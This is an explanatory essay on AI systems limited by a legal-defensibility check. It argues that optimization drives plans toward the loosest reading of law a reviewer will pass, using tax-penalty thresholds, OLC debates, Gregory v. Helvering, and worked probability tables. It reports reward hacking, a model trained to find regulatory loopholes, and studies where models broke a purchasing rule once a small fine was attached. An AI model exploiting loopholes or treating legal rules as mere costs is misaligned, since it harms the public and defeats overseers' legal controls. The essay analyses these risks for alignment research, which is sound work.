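# Legal defensibility as a constraint on AI systems, and the drift toward permissive readings of law

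## The argument and the background it needs

A legal position is defensible when someone could argue for it with a respectable amount of legal support, whether or not a court would accept it. An organisation can use defensibility as a limit on what an AI system may do. Suppose a system plans delivery rounds, a company's tax affairs or a military campaign, and its designers score each plan by how well it achieves the assigned goal. Before anyone carries out a plan, it goes through a legal check, where a reviewer, who may be a person or another model, accepts or rejects it based only on whether someone could defend it legally.

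According to one argument, AI systems constrained by legal defensibility will settle on the loosest interpretation of the law that still gets past the reviewer, and the standard of what is defensible will loosen over time. These two claims need different evidence, and a person can consistently accept the first and reject the second. Both rely on a few simple ideas from machine learning and law.

### Reward and constraint

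A reward is a number that designers assign to what a system does, high for results they want and low for those they do not. Optimization is any procedure that raises that number. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model to make the kinds of output that earned high rewards more likely. When planning, a system can also draft many plans and keep the one that scores best. The mission reward is the score for achieving the assigned goal.

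AI systems are optimized for what their designers scored, which may differ from what the designers meant. In *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021), the security researcher Bruce Schneier describes a programmer whose robot vacuum kept bumping into furniture. The programmer rewarded an AI for avoiding contact with the vacuum's bumper sensors, and it learned to drive the vacuum backward because there were no sensors on the back. AI researchers call this reward hacking.

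A plan can achieve a goal to a greater or lesser degree, but it either meets a constraint or is excluded, and it gains nothing by meeting the constraint comfortably. So if legality is a constraint, a plan that every lawyer would approve ranks no higher than one that a single lawyer could just about defend, and the mission reward alone decides between them. Designers could instead include legality in the reward, as a penalty that grows with legal doubt. But a large enough gain elsewhere would outweigh the penalty, so a hard limit looks more cautious.

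In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built an arrangement much like this for an experiment on regulatory loopholes. Their model wrote plans for someone acting under a set of regulations, such as a traveller buying airline tickets. A plan received zero reward if it broke any rule on a running list of closed loopholes. Every other well-formed plan received a reward equal to its rank among the plans drafted alongside it, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus 0.5, or plus 1 if it beat the best earlier score. The formula did not measure how close a plan came to breaking a rule.

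People rarely spell out the limits they expect others to keep to. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt considers a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. May the agent use any platform, or do unstated limits apply? A human employee would fill in many of those limits from common sense. Telling the agent it may do "anything legally defensible" states a limit explicitly, and this is attractive because legislators and courts have already done most of the drafting.

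### Why one rule has several readings

A reading is an interpretation of a legal rule that determines which acts the rule allows. Most rules admit more than one reading. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to the need to apply incomplete rules and broad principles to unforeseen situations in their survey of the field, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They add that all instructions in ordinary language have this problem, including the written specifications that AI companies use to shape their models. *LegalSim* (2025), a simulation of legal proceedings with AI agents, gives further reasons why law is exposed to systems that optimize: it is highly codified, opposing parties contest it, and adjudication varies.

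Suppose a street sign reads "No stopping except for loading", and a courier stops there.

On the best reading, the courier may stop for as long as it takes to move goods between the van and a building. The best reading is the one that an impartial interpreter thinks the legal materials support most strongly, and here the sign's wording and its evident purpose of keeping the street clear both support this reading. But the courier's lawyer might say that loading includes the wait at the counter while the shop finds and wraps the parcel, because nobody can load goods that are not ready. A tribunal might well reject this argument, but a lawyer could make it without embarrassment, so the reading is defensible. If the courier parks an empty van there to eat lunch, the stop is a plain violation, because no argument about the meaning of "loading" will help.

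The reading that covers counter waits is also more permissive, since it allows every stop that the best reading allows and some others. It passes a legal check if it meets the defensibility threshold, which is the minimum legal support a position needs to be accepted. In some fields, lawyers state this threshold as the chance that the position would be upheld.

### The argument in numbered steps

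Suppose the courier's employer uses planning software whose mission reward is the number of parcels delivered per hour.

1. The law leaves a range of readings open on questions that matter to the plan.
2. The legal check accepts every reading above the defensibility threshold and treats all of them alike.
3. Permissive readings allow more acts than their rivals do.
4. Some of those extra acts raise the mission reward.
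5. The system can search the range, by trying out many plans or many legal arguments for them.

Therefore the system selects the most permissive reading that passes.

In the courier's case, vans can make more stops an hour if they are allowed to stand outside while drivers wait at the counter, so the highest-scoring schedules will rely on those waits. The reviewer asks only whether the company could defend these schedules, and so approves them. The software ranks schedules, and the top ones are lawful only if the loose reading of "loading" is right. Nobody has told it to prefer that reading, and it need not represent the meaning of "loading" at all. The argument therefore doesn't assume bad intentions in the designers or the software.

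"Most permissive" is shorthand, because readings can't always be ranked from strict to loose. One might allow counter waits and forbid double parking, while another does the reverse. The system then ends up with whichever reading allows the better schedule. A reading that permits more acts has no advantage if those acts don't help the mission. With those qualifications, the conclusion follows from the premises in a short step that a simple proof can make exact. Anyone who disputes the conclusion has to dispute a premise. The obvious candidate is the second, because a reviewer who asked for the best reading would reject the counter waits, and the selection would stop there.

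The argument also claims that the range of defensible readings gradually widens, because each accepted reading supports the next. This is called interpretive drift. Once the reviewer has approved waits at the counter for a year, a ten-minute wait for a customer to come home looks like a modest extension, and the company can now say that it has always treated waiting as part of loading.

Drift depends on past approvals counting as support in later checks, which the numbered argument does not assume. A reviewer who went back to the sign and the statute every time would prevent this kind of drift but would not stop permissive readings from being selected. An office of human lawyers could also drift without any software.

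### Where the idea comes from

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that anyone who wants to know only the law must look at it as a "bad man" would. The bad man does not care about his neighbours' ethical rules, but he wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. To him, a legal duty is only a prediction that the courts will make him suffer if he does or fails to do certain things. He sees no difference between a fine for an act and a tax of the same amount on it.

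Holmes offered the bad man's view as a method of study. He asked his audience not to mistake it for cynicism, and he thought that practicing law tends to make good citizens. In his centenary essay *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, David Luban (1997) argues that Holmes's liking for radical rhetoric led him to overstate his point. The bad man is therefore a poor guide to what Holmes thought people should be like, but a better guide to a system whose only connection to the law is the risk of rejection.

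Even there the fit is imperfect, because the system is less constrained than the bad man. He fears the court, so he needs an accurate forecast of its judgment. If his lawyer gives a position a 30 per cent chance, he has to consider the 70 per cent chance of losing, and he will probably stay away if the penalty is heavy. A system under a defensibility check needs only an argument that meets the reviewer's threshold. The chance that a court would later condemn the plan does not lower the system's reward, unless the designers have included that risk in it.

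Schneier applies this idea to AI. He defines a hack as something that follows the rules of a system while subverting their intent, and tax avoidance is one of his examples. He imagines giving an AI all of the world's laws and regulations, along with its financial information in real time, and setting it the goal of "maximum profit legally". He guesses that this would produce many new hacks, including some that nobody would ever notice because they are beyond human understanding. "Legally" is the only constraint in this thought experiment, and the instruction doesn't specify which reading of the law it refers to.

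A lawyer may object that this describes the legal profession. Kolt and colleagues largely accept this, saying that an AI system that exploits loopholes would not necessarily differ much from lawyers who routinely do the same for their clients. But Schneier's Belfer Center essay argues that people are restrained by concern for their reputation, fear of punishment, limited time, and conflicting impulses. A planning system has none of these restraints unless someone builds them in, and it can try far more plans than a law firm can.

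*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) contrasts the bad man with people who take what the philosopher H. L. A. Hart described as the "internal point of view". These people use legal rules as standards for judging their own conduct as well as other people's. An agent with that attitude might respect a rule's purpose as well as its wording. Kolt thinks an approach based on sanctions would fail in Schneier's scenario, but he calls it an open question whether anyone can build an agent that holds the internal point of view.

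*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents refuse illegal acts even when those acts serve the people they work for, and there is now a workshop literature on such proposals. Such an agent still needs an interpretation of the law to determine which acts are illegal, and the numbered argument applies to the choice of interpretation.

### What is established and what is conjecture

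Few would dispute that the law leaves a range of readings open, but the width of that range is less settled. A demand for legal support is stricter than a demand for logical form, which would rule nothing out. As Holmes wrote, "You can give any conclusion a logical form." Kolt and colleagues list some of the things that narrow the range, including precedent, the canons that courts use to interpret statutes, and professional rules against frivolous claims. Premise 1 therefore holds more strongly in some fields than in others.

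Premise 3 is true by definition. Premise 2 is true only if somebody chooses the design it describes. Whether premise 4 is true depends on the field. It seems very likely to hold in tax, where Schneier cites estimates that American companies avoided nearly $200 billion in US taxes in 2017. It would be false in any field where the best reading of the law already allowed everything useful to the mission.

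The evidence on premise 5 has changed most. In 2021 Schneier thought that ambiguity would protect most human institutions for some time, because an AI would have trouble with rules that do not translate into code, and he called the matter primarily tomorrow's problem. Five years later Liu and colleagues took 32 real sets of regulations, removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes, and trained a mid-sized open model to score well under the older rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. On average, its plans matched 61.25 per cent of the removed amendments. The same number of plans from the model before this training matched 53.75 per cent, so a good part of the search needs no special training.

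This supports the argument, with limits. The loopholes are public, so they may have been in the model's original training data. Another language model both simulated the institutions and judged the matches, though its verdicts agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. Liu and colleagues claim to have evidence for a mechanism, not a measurement of real-world damage. The larger limitation for this argument is that the check in their experiment was a list of forbidden moves, and no reviewer weighed one interpretation against another. The result therefore bears more directly on the search for gaps in rules than on the search for favourable readings.

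Interpretive drift in AI systems is the most conjectural part of the argument. The experiment provides no evidence about it, because the researchers closed each loophole once the model had exploited it. The rules therefore became tighter after each success, not looser as drift supposes. The complete arrangement, a working planner with a mission reward and a reviewer who tests only for defensibility, is also a supposition about systems that people might build. Kolt and colleagues write that developers do not currently specifically design AI systems to respect the law.

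## What makes a legal position defensible

A reviewer who accepts every defensible plan still has to decide how much legal support is enough. "Defensible" could cover any argument a lawyer can make without risking a sanction, or only a position that would probably win in court. American tax advisers distinguish these meanings more carefully than most lawyers do, because Congress has tied penalties to them. US government lawyers have argued over the same choice in matters of war, where the stakes are higher and the definitions much looser.

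### The levels of confidence in tax law

A taxpayer who wants to claim a doubtful deduction may ask a tax lawyer for an opinion, a formal document that analyses the facts and the law and gives the likelihood that the claim would survive a challenge from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Lawyers express this likelihood in stock phrases, which the table lists from weakest to strongest. The definitions mostly follow the regulations and professional standards collected in The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions*, and most of the percentages come from tax lawyer Robert Wood's *Reasonable Basis, Underdog of Tax Opinions* (2022).

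| Level | Definition | Customary chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Not frivolous | Not patently improper | 10–20% |
| Reasonable basis | Rests reasonably on one or more recognised authorities | Disputed, from 10% to about 33% |
| Realistic possibility of success | The adviser believes in good faith that the position has a realistic possibility of succeeding on its merits | About 33% |
| Substantial authority | The supporting authorities have substantial weight in relation to the opposing ones | About 40% |
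| More likely than not | The adviser reasonably concludes in good faith that the chance of success is above 50% | Over 50% |
| Should | A term from opinion practice, with no definition in the penalty rules | 60% or more |
| Will | A term from opinion practice, with no definition in the penalty rules | 90% or more |

Wood's list omits "realistic possibility of success", which the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, still uses as its default standard where a tax authority sets none of its own. The one-in-three figure comes from Treasury regulations that governed paid preparers until Congress changed their standard in 2007.

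"Authorities" here means official sources such as statutes, regulations, court decisions, IRS rulings and congressional committee reports. A tax lawyer's own opinion does not count, though the sources it relies on do. A revenue ruling, which the IRS publishes for general use, outweighs a private letter ruling addressed to one taxpayer, and a letter ruling more than ten years old weighs even less. A position can also qualify when it is supported only by a well-reasoned reading of the statute, so a new argument that no court has considered can reach a high level.

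Under the same regulations, more than one position on the same item can have substantial authority. Two taxpayers could treat identical payments in opposite ways and both meet the standard, although at most one of them has the best reading.

Advisers disagree most about reasonable basis. The Treasury calls it a "relatively high standard", one that a "merely arguable" position does not meet, but gives no percentage. Hatfield, in *Ethical Problems for Tax Lawyers*, puts it at 10 to 20 per cent, the range Wood gives for a position that is merely not frivolous. According to Wood, the AICPA settled on 20 per cent, and officials from the IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility used 25 per cent at a seminar in 2021. In 2019, Wood put it at one in three, until another tax lawyer persuaded him that this was too high. Yet Wood (2024), in *How Tax Opinions Help Solidify Tax Positions And Prevent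 Penalties*, again gives roughly one in three. At that figure, reasonable basis would be no easier to meet than the "realistic possibility of success" standard.

Even by the IRS officials' figure, the government would be expected to win about three out of four challenges to positions at exactly this level. Audits are rare, so the IRS would challenge few of these positions, but advisers have to estimate the chance of winning as if an audit were certain.

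### What each level buys

A taxpayer who takes a position and loses owes the unpaid tax with interest, regardless of her lawyer's opinion. The levels determine whether she also owes a penalty. Section 6662 of the tax code adds 20 per cent of the underpayment if she was negligent or if the understatement was "substantial". Hatfield explains that, for an individual, "substantial" means more than the greater of $5,000 or 10 per cent of the tax owed.

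Suppose a taxpayer owed $200,000 but paid only $150,000 because she claimed a deduction that a court later rejects. The $50,000 shortfall is substantial, so she could face a $10,000 penalty. If she had substantial authority for the deduction, she owes no penalty, even if she never disclosed it to the IRS. If she had only a reasonable basis, she avoids the penalty if she disclosed the position, usually on a form attached to her return. FBT Gibbons' *Avoiding IRS Accuracy Penalties for a Substantial Underpayment of Tax*, a law firm's guide for people filing 2025 returns, describes the same two ways to avoid the penalty.

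If her position had a reasonable basis but she did not disclose it, it does not count as negligent, according to The Tax Adviser's *The Accuracy-Related Penalty (Part I)*. She is still liable for the $10,000 penalty because the understatement was substantial. A position that is merely not frivolous gives her no protection, even if she discloses it. Whatever the strength of her position, she can also avoid the penalty by showing that she had reasonable cause and acted in good faith, for example by relying on an adviser who knew all the relevant facts.

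Section 6694 applies nearly the same thresholds to tax return preparers. They need substantial authority for an undisclosed position, or a reasonable basis for a disclosed one. If they knew or should have known that a position fell short, and it led to an understatement, they owe $1,000 or half their income from the return, whichever is greater. For wilful or reckless conduct, the penalty rises to the greater of $5,000 or 75 per cent of that income. Preparers can avoid the lower penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith.

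Congress set a stricter standard for tax shelters, which are broadly arrangements meant mainly to avoid tax. A preparer's position on a shelter must be more likely than not to succeed, even if it is disclosed. The taxpayer must also reasonably believe that her chance of success is above 50 per cent. The statutes never require more than this, so a "should" or "will" opinion only gives extra comfort.

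The tax code's threshold of defensibility therefore depends on how much the taxpayer discloses and how prone the area is to abuse. A position that meets the threshold can still be wrong, and if the taxpayer loses, the government still collects the tax. The legal check in the numbered argument has no later stage at which a wrong position is corrected.

### The best view of the law, or a reasonable one

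The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) in the US Justice Department advises the President and federal agencies on what the law lets them do. Its conclusions bind the executive branch unless the Attorney General or the President overrules them. A memo the office wrote in 2002 on the federal statute against torture became notorious for how much it would have allowed interrogators to do. Nineteen of the office's former lawyers responded with *Principles to Guide the Office of Legal Counsel* (Dellinger, Johnsen, Moss and colleagues, 2004). It rejected the "advocacy model", in which lawyers construct "merely plausible" arguments for whatever the client wants to do.

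The Office of Legal Counsel later adopted a similar standard. In *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010), the office's acting head, David Barron, told its lawyers to give their "best understanding of what the law requires" rather than "an advocate's defense" of the action that an agency or the administration proposed. He explained that the office often handles new questions that courts are unlikely to resolve, so its advice may be final. If its lawyers conclude that a plan is unlawful, they should try to suggest a lawful alternative.

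Dellinger and colleagues accepted a lower threshold for litigation. When someone challenges an act of Congress, the Justice Department normally defends the act if it can make a reasonable argument, even one that is not the best view of the law. In court, an opponent answers the argument and a judge decides, but often neither happens when the office advises the President in private.

Robert Bauer, a former White House Counsel under President Obama, thinks the higher standard is too demanding in a national security crisis. *The National Security Lawyer, In Crisis* (Bauer, 2018) examines Franklin Roosevelt's 1940 deal to give Britain destroyers in exchange for bases and John F. Kennedy's 1962 naval quarantine of Cuba. In both cases, he finds, the lawyers reached a conclusion that suited the policy but was far from the best view of the law. He sees no reason to expect future presidents to accept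 the best view as a limit.

Bauer also doubts that a best view always exists. One reading may be only barely better than the others, or better only in the opinion of the lawyers who chose it. Lawyers who seem to disagree about the law may really disagree about the policy. Bauer asks why the President should give up a policy he considers vital if lawyers can offer a reasonable defence of it. Once they have labelled another reading "best", departing from that reading damages the President politically.

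Bauer would instead let lawyers in a crisis rely on a reasonable reading of the law that they hold in good faith, but not on arguments that only look like legal arguments. He would require OLC to keep its usual role in most of its work, and the administration to publish its legal position and explain how it organised its legal advice.

Jack Goldsmith, who headed OLC in 2003 and 2004, accepts much of this history. But in *Executive Branch Crisis Lawyering and the "Best View"* (2018), he points out that a standard can be unrealistic without being wrong, and that its failure in practice does not show that Bauer's standard is right. An aggressive reading does less harm where a court can correct it, but courts rarely review the decisions Bauer has in mind. Goldsmith thinks Bauer never explains how a president complies with the law by following a reading that is, by hypothesis, worse than another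 available one.

Goldsmith also doubts that anyone could maintain the distinction between a reasonable reading and an erroneous one, or between a crisis and ordinary business. His example is the 2011 bombing of Libya, which Obama continued past a statutory 60-day limit on the theory that it did not amount to "hostilities". Bauer had helped develop that theory and considered it reasonable. Goldsmith saw serious weaknesses in it, and he was not sure that the situation was a crisis at all, since Libya posed no threat to the United States. Bauer's own account shows lawyers bending legal limits under pressure, and Goldsmith expects them to bend these limits too. He does not expect publication to restrain them, because none of the administrations Bauer studied gave a candid account of how it reached its decision.

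This reply uses Bauer's evidence against him. His two cases suggest that a best-view standard won't stop a determined president in a crisis, but they give no reason to think that a looser standard would. A higher standard might still help at the margin, by making it harder for a lawyer to slip from a reasonable reading to an erroneous one. Still, Goldsmith places himself somewhere between the two standards and admits that his position yields no definite rule.

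*What About When the Best View Is The Best View?* (Fonzone and Remus, 2018) argues that the President's lawyers should tell him what they consider the best view of the law. Fonzone and Remus, who both worked as lawyers in the Obama White House, agree with Bauer that the best view should not bind the President, and they know of nobody who thinks it should. But they think a president who knows only that an option is reasonable cannot judge how much legal risk he is taking. Courts, Congress and foreign governments will form their own views of the law anyway, so he may as well learn of the problem early.

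Fonzone and Remus also question whether two cases that ended well are representative. The Iran-Contra affair and the 2002 torture memo might support a different conclusion, and the public seldom hears about plans that lawyers stopped. Fonzone and Remus did not review the history systematically, so their objection is a reason to doubt Bauer's conclusion, not evidence for the opposite one.

Their argument also applies to a reviewer of AI plans. If the reviewer answers only "defensible", the people responsible for the system can't tell whether they have accepted a position with a 90% chance of winning or a 25% chance. Bauer reserves the lower standard for emergencies and wants the government to defend its choice in public, so his proposal is not a precedent for such a check.

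### The right to take what the law allows

Someone might object that this asks too much of people who are within their rights. Anyone may do what the law allows, and nobody has to pay more tax than the statute requires. On this view, a planner that finds the most permissive reading is doing what any well-advised taxpayer does.

The best-known statement of this right comes from a case that the taxpayer lost. Evelyn Gregory owned all the stock of United Mortgage, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money, but if United Mortgage had distributed them to her, she would have owed tax on a dividend. In September 1928 she created a company called Averill and had United Mortgage transfer the Monitor shares to it in return for Averill stock issued to her. Six days after creating Averill, she dissolved it and received the Monitor shares. She then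 sold them and reported a capital gain, which the law taxed at a lower rate. Averill did no other business.

The tax statute exempted stock that a shareholder received in a corporate "reorganization". It defined the term to include a company's transfer of assets to another company that it or its shareholders controlled. Gregory's steps fitted this wording, and in 1932 the Board of Tax Appeals, a specialist tribunal, ruled in her favour.

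Judge Learned Hand reversed that decision for the federal appeals court in *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934). He agreed that people may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes "as low as possible", that they have no "patriotic duty" to pay more, and that a transaction does not lose an exemption just because someone chose it to avoid tax. But he wrote that the meaning of a sentence may be more than that of its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". He concluded that Congress had meant the exemption to cover only reorganizations undertaken for reasons connected with the business, and Averill conducted no business.

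The Supreme Court affirmed unanimously in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Justice George Sutherland wrote that nobody could doubt a taxpayer's right to reduce her taxes "by means which the law permits". He then asked whether Gregory had done what the statute intended, and found only a transfer of shares disguised as a reorganization.

The right that both judges recognised covers only what the law permits, so it couldn't settle the parties' dispute over whether the law permitted this scheme. Gregory's position was clearly defensible, since it fitted the text and had persuaded a tribunal, yet she still owed the tax. A lawyer who gives more weight to a statute's wording than Hand did may think the Board was right. But that lawyer is arguing that Gregory's reading was the best one, not that a defensible reading should have been enough.

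A legal position can rest on a clear permission or a doubtful one. A worker who pays into a retirement account to get the deduction that Congress created for it relies on a clear permission. Her wish to save tax doesn't count against her, and she doesn't need a lawyer to estimate her chances. Gregory relied on a doubtful permission, so she was betting on how a court would read the statute. The courier from the earlier example relies on a clear permission when he stops to carry boxes into a shop, and on a doubtful one when he waits at the counter.

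Relying on a doubtful permission is sometimes reasonable, because the law is often unclear and people who acted only on clear permissions would give up many things that courts would have allowed. Tax rules let a taxpayer take a doubtful position without a penalty if she has enough support for it and, where the support is weaker, discloses it. If she loses, she still owes the tax. A check for defensibility alone allows equally doubtful positions without requiring disclosure or making anyone bear the loss when they fail.

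## Why optimization settles at the edge of the defensible range

A defensibility check rules out some acts, and the AI system chooses among the rest based on the mission reward. Set notation shows why the system tends to choose an act with weak legal support, and the conditions this requires.

### The permitted set

Let A(r) be the set of acts that a reading r allows. Let d(r) be the reading's legal support, measured here as the chance that it would win in court, and let t be the defensibility threshold. The reviewer passes an act if at least one reading with d(r) ≥ t allows it. The system can therefore choose from the set

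P(t) = the union of A(r) over every reading r with d(r) ≥ t.

The permitted set is the union of the sets of acts allowed by each reading that passes review, so an act needs only one such reading in its favour and the stricter readings have no effect. The best reading of the courier's street sign forbids waiting at the counter, but waiting is still permitted if a looser reading of "loading" passes. If the reviewer instead required an act to be lawful under every plausible reading, the permitted set would be the intersection of these sets, which is usually much smaller.

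Let V(a) be the mission reward for an act a. The system picks the act in P(t) with the highest V. Suppose the readings are nested, so that each looser reading allows everything the stricter ones allow and something more. Then P(t) is A(r*), where r* is the most permissive reading that passes. The best act in A(r*) scores at least as high as the best act under any stricter reading, because A(r*) contains that act too. If one of the extra acts scores higher than any act the stricter readings allow, the system picks an act that no stricter reading permits. Lowering t can add acts to P(t) but never removes any, so the system's best score rises or stays the same.

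When a reviewer checks the acts in a plan one at a time, each act can rely on a different reading of the law, and those readings can conflict. The courier's employer might count the same wait at the counter as loading under the street sign and as rest under a rule limiting drivers' working hours. Each position might pass alone, but a court that heard both from the same company might well reject one of them.

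The edge is easy to see when a legal standard has a natural scale. Certain American corporate reorganizations are tax-free only if a company transfers "substantially all" of its assets, and the statute gives no percentage. In *Probabilistic Compliance* (2017), the tax scholar Alex Raskolnikov imagines a lawyer whose best estimate of the required share is 60 per cent. She thinks it probably lies between 50 and 70 per cent, and almost certainly between 40 and 80. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points roughly matches those beliefs. On that curve, a company whose threshold is an even chance of winning must transfer 60 per cent of its assets. With a threshold of one in three, it needs to transfer only about 56 per cent, and with one in ten, about 47. If transferring assets is costly, the company will transfer only the minimum that meets its threshold.

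Vaguer law also gives the system more room when the threshold is below one half, and less when it is above. If the lawyer were twice as uncertain, the one-in-ten threshold would let the company stop at about 34 per cent instead of 47, while a nine-in-ten threshold would raise the required transfer from about 73 per cent to 86.

### The same result in constrained training

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, has a closely related theorem. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a system that maximizes reward while keeping some unwanted effect within a limit. If the limit reduces the reward the system can get, every optimal policy reaches the limit. A policy that stayed below it could get more reward without exceeding it, by mixing in a little of some behaviour that produces more reward and more of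 the unwanted effect.

Engineers in this field treat unspent budget as a shortcoming. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) compares training methods on simulated control tasks with a cost budget of 25, and rates a solution as better when its reward is higher and its cost is closer to 25. This makes sense when the engineers have set the budget at a cost they are willing to accept.

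Lawmakers did not choose most defensibility thresholds in that way. The levels in the tax code mark where penalties begin. Yet Michael Doran (2009), in *Tax Penalties and Tax Compliance*, argues that penalties determine what the law demands of taxpayers, since they separate those who comply from those who do not. By his account, a taxpayer whose transaction is not abusive may base her return on a position with as little as a one-in-five chance of winning. If a designer borrows that figure for a legal check, optimization tends to push plans down toward it, though the designer may expect most plans to exceed it.

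People also have little reason to exceed a legal threshold by much. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, point out that an unassailable position brings no more benefit than one that just passes. A careful company still leaves some margin, because it doesn't know exactly where the regulator will draw the line, and misjudging it is expensive. A planning system that learns the reviewer's verdict before anyone acts needs less margin, and even less if it can resubmit a rejected plan to a reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes.

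### A worked example

The table gives an example with invented numbers. The system can choose one of five acts, each requiring a different reading of the law, from the strict reading A to the very permissive reading E. The last three columns compare the acts when the designers replace the threshold with some form of loss.

| Reading needed | Chance of winning | Worth to the mission | Worth minus expected loss, L = 20 | Worth minus expected loss, L = 40 | Expected worth if losing forfeits the gain |
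|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9.0 |
| B | 0.70 | 14 | 8 | 2 | 9.8 |
| C | 0.55 | 17 | 8 | −1 | 9.35 |
| D | 0.35 | 25 | 12 | −1 | 8.75 |
| E | 0.15 | 30 | 13 | −4 | 4.5 |

With a threshold of one half, A, B and C pass, and the system selects C because it is worth the most. With a threshold of one third, D also passes, and the system selects it. With Doran's figure of one in five, the system still selects D, because E falls just short. With a threshold of one tenth, E passes too, and the system selects it, though a court would probably condemn that act about six times in seven.

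The selected act can be somewhat above the threshold. C has a 55 per cent chance because the table has no act between 50 and 55. With hundreds of possible acts instead of five, the gaps would be smaller and the selected act would usually be closer to the threshold.

### Penalties instead of a threshold

Suppose the designers drop the threshold and instead subtract a loss, L, whenever a court holds an act unlawful. An act with probability p of winning in court then has an expected score of its worth minus (1 − p) × L. If L is 20, D's expected score is 25 − 0.65 × 20, or 12.

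At L = 20 the system selects E, the most doubtful act, because E's extra value outweighs the penalty for its extra risk. The penalty is meant to discourage doubtful acts, but here it does so less effectively than a threshold of one in five would. At L = 40 the system selects A, the safest act, which is a stricter result than a more-likely-than-not threshold would produce.

The system's choice changes abruptly as the loss increases. It chooses E for any loss below 25, D between 25 and about 27, and A above that. It never chooses B or C. If doing nothing scores zero, a loss above 100 rules out even A, which has a 90 per cent chance of being lawful. A weak penalty therefore fails to deter a legally risky act when the mission gains enough from it, while a very strong one prevents acts that are very likely to be legal.

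A penalty that works for small missions can also fail for large ones. If every act in the table were worth twice as much, L = 40 would have the same effect as L = 20 has now, and the system would choose E again. Imperfect enforcement causes the same problem, since a loss of 40 has an expected weight of 20 if courts examine only half of all acts. A threshold avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on the size of the gain or the chance of getting caught. But it also doesn't depend on how much harm the act would do if it is unlawful.

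In the last column, the consequence is milder: losing in court forfeits the gain, with no further penalty. The system then selects B, which has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Raskolnikov models this case with a company that chooses how much effort to put into compliance and a regulator that is certain to examine the result. In his simulations, companies usually take positions with better than even odds, even without a penalty. At three levels of legal uncertainty, the most profitable position had a 70, 84 or 98 per cent chance of success, with the highest chance where the law was clearest. He adds that public companies rarely go ahead with a reorganization when their lawyers can offer only a "more likely than not" opinion.

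This suggests that well-advised companies often stay well away from the edge, which is an objection to treating human practice as proof of the argument. They stay away because they expect someone to check and expect to lose the benefit if they are wrong. Raskolnikov's model predicts that if the chance of scrutiny falls below about 10 per cent, rational companies will evade the law. In the illustration, if courts examine only half of all acts and take back the gain when they find a violation, the system selects E again. A system whose only legal test comes before the act faces no later scrutiny, like a company that will never be audited.

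One experiment suggests that current AI models can treat a rule as either a binding limit or one factor to weigh against others, depending on how people describe it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) set up 12 language models as purchasing assistants for a company. They told the models that a state regulation now required purchases above $1,000 to go to suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying cost an extra $2,400.

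When the prompt mentioned no penalty, Google's Gemini 3 Flash always chose a certified supplier. When the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, the model chose one only 34 per cent of the time. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it always chose one again. Expected value explains the difference between the two fines, but not why a small fine led to less compliance than no fine. Apparently the model treated the rule as a limit until a fine was attached, and then as a cost. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of daycare centres, where parents picked up their children late more often once there was a fine for it.

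Gemma 4 31B fell from 100 to 48 per cent when the small fine appeared, but five of the 12 models stayed at 100. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so small differences mean little, though the largest drops are well beyond chance. The regulation's requirements were clear, so the experiment is evidence about how models treat penalties and constraints, but not about how they choose between readings of the law.

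### Several doubtful readings in one plan

A long plan raises more than one legal question. Suppose a plan depends on five independent readings, each with a 40 per cent chance of being right. Each reading passes a threshold of one third, but the chance that all five are right is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. On average, three of the five will be wrong. A reviewer who checks the readings one by one therefore approves a plan that is almost certain to break the law somewhere.

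Optimization makes such plans more likely. Once a reading counts as defensible, the system faces no penalty for using it, so it does so wherever that adds to the mission reward. A plan that raises 50 legal questions may rely on a doubtful reading for every question where the looser answer earns more reward.

A stricter threshold, such as requiring each legal reading to be more likely than not correct, can still allow a plan that is probably unlawful. If a plan depends on five independent readings, each with a 55 per cent chance of being correct, the whole plan has about a 5 per cent chance of being lawful. For the plan to have an even chance, each reading would need about an 87 per cent chance. The reviewer could apply the threshold to the whole plan instead, but would then have to stop the system from dividing one plan into several smaller submissions.

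These figures assume that the readings are independent, but legal questions often aren't. If all five readings depend on the same disputed point, such as whether waiting ever counts as loading, they are either all right or all wrong, and the plan has a 40 per cent chance of being wholly lawful. Intermediate cases are more typical. Suppose there is an even chance that the courts will take a literal approach to a new statute. Each reading has a 70 per cent chance of being right if they do and a 10 per cent chance if they don't. Each still has a 40 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all five are right is about 8 per cent. That chance is zero if any two of the readings contradict each other.

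Correlation changes how the errors are spread, but the average number of wrong readings stays at three. All five readings are wrong about 8 per cent of the time if they are independent, and 60 per cent of the time if they all depend on one point. An organisation that wants to avoid any violation would prefer the correlated plan, while one that could survive a few violations but not all five might prefer the independent one. A reviewer who knows only that each reading is defensible can't tell these plans apart.

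### Edge instantiation and nearest unblocked strategy

The tendency extends beyond law. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, calls the general version "edge instantiation". According to *Edge instantiation*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, the solution that scores highest on a stated goal tends to be an extreme case that the person who stated the goal would find unnatural or would not count as an instance of it.

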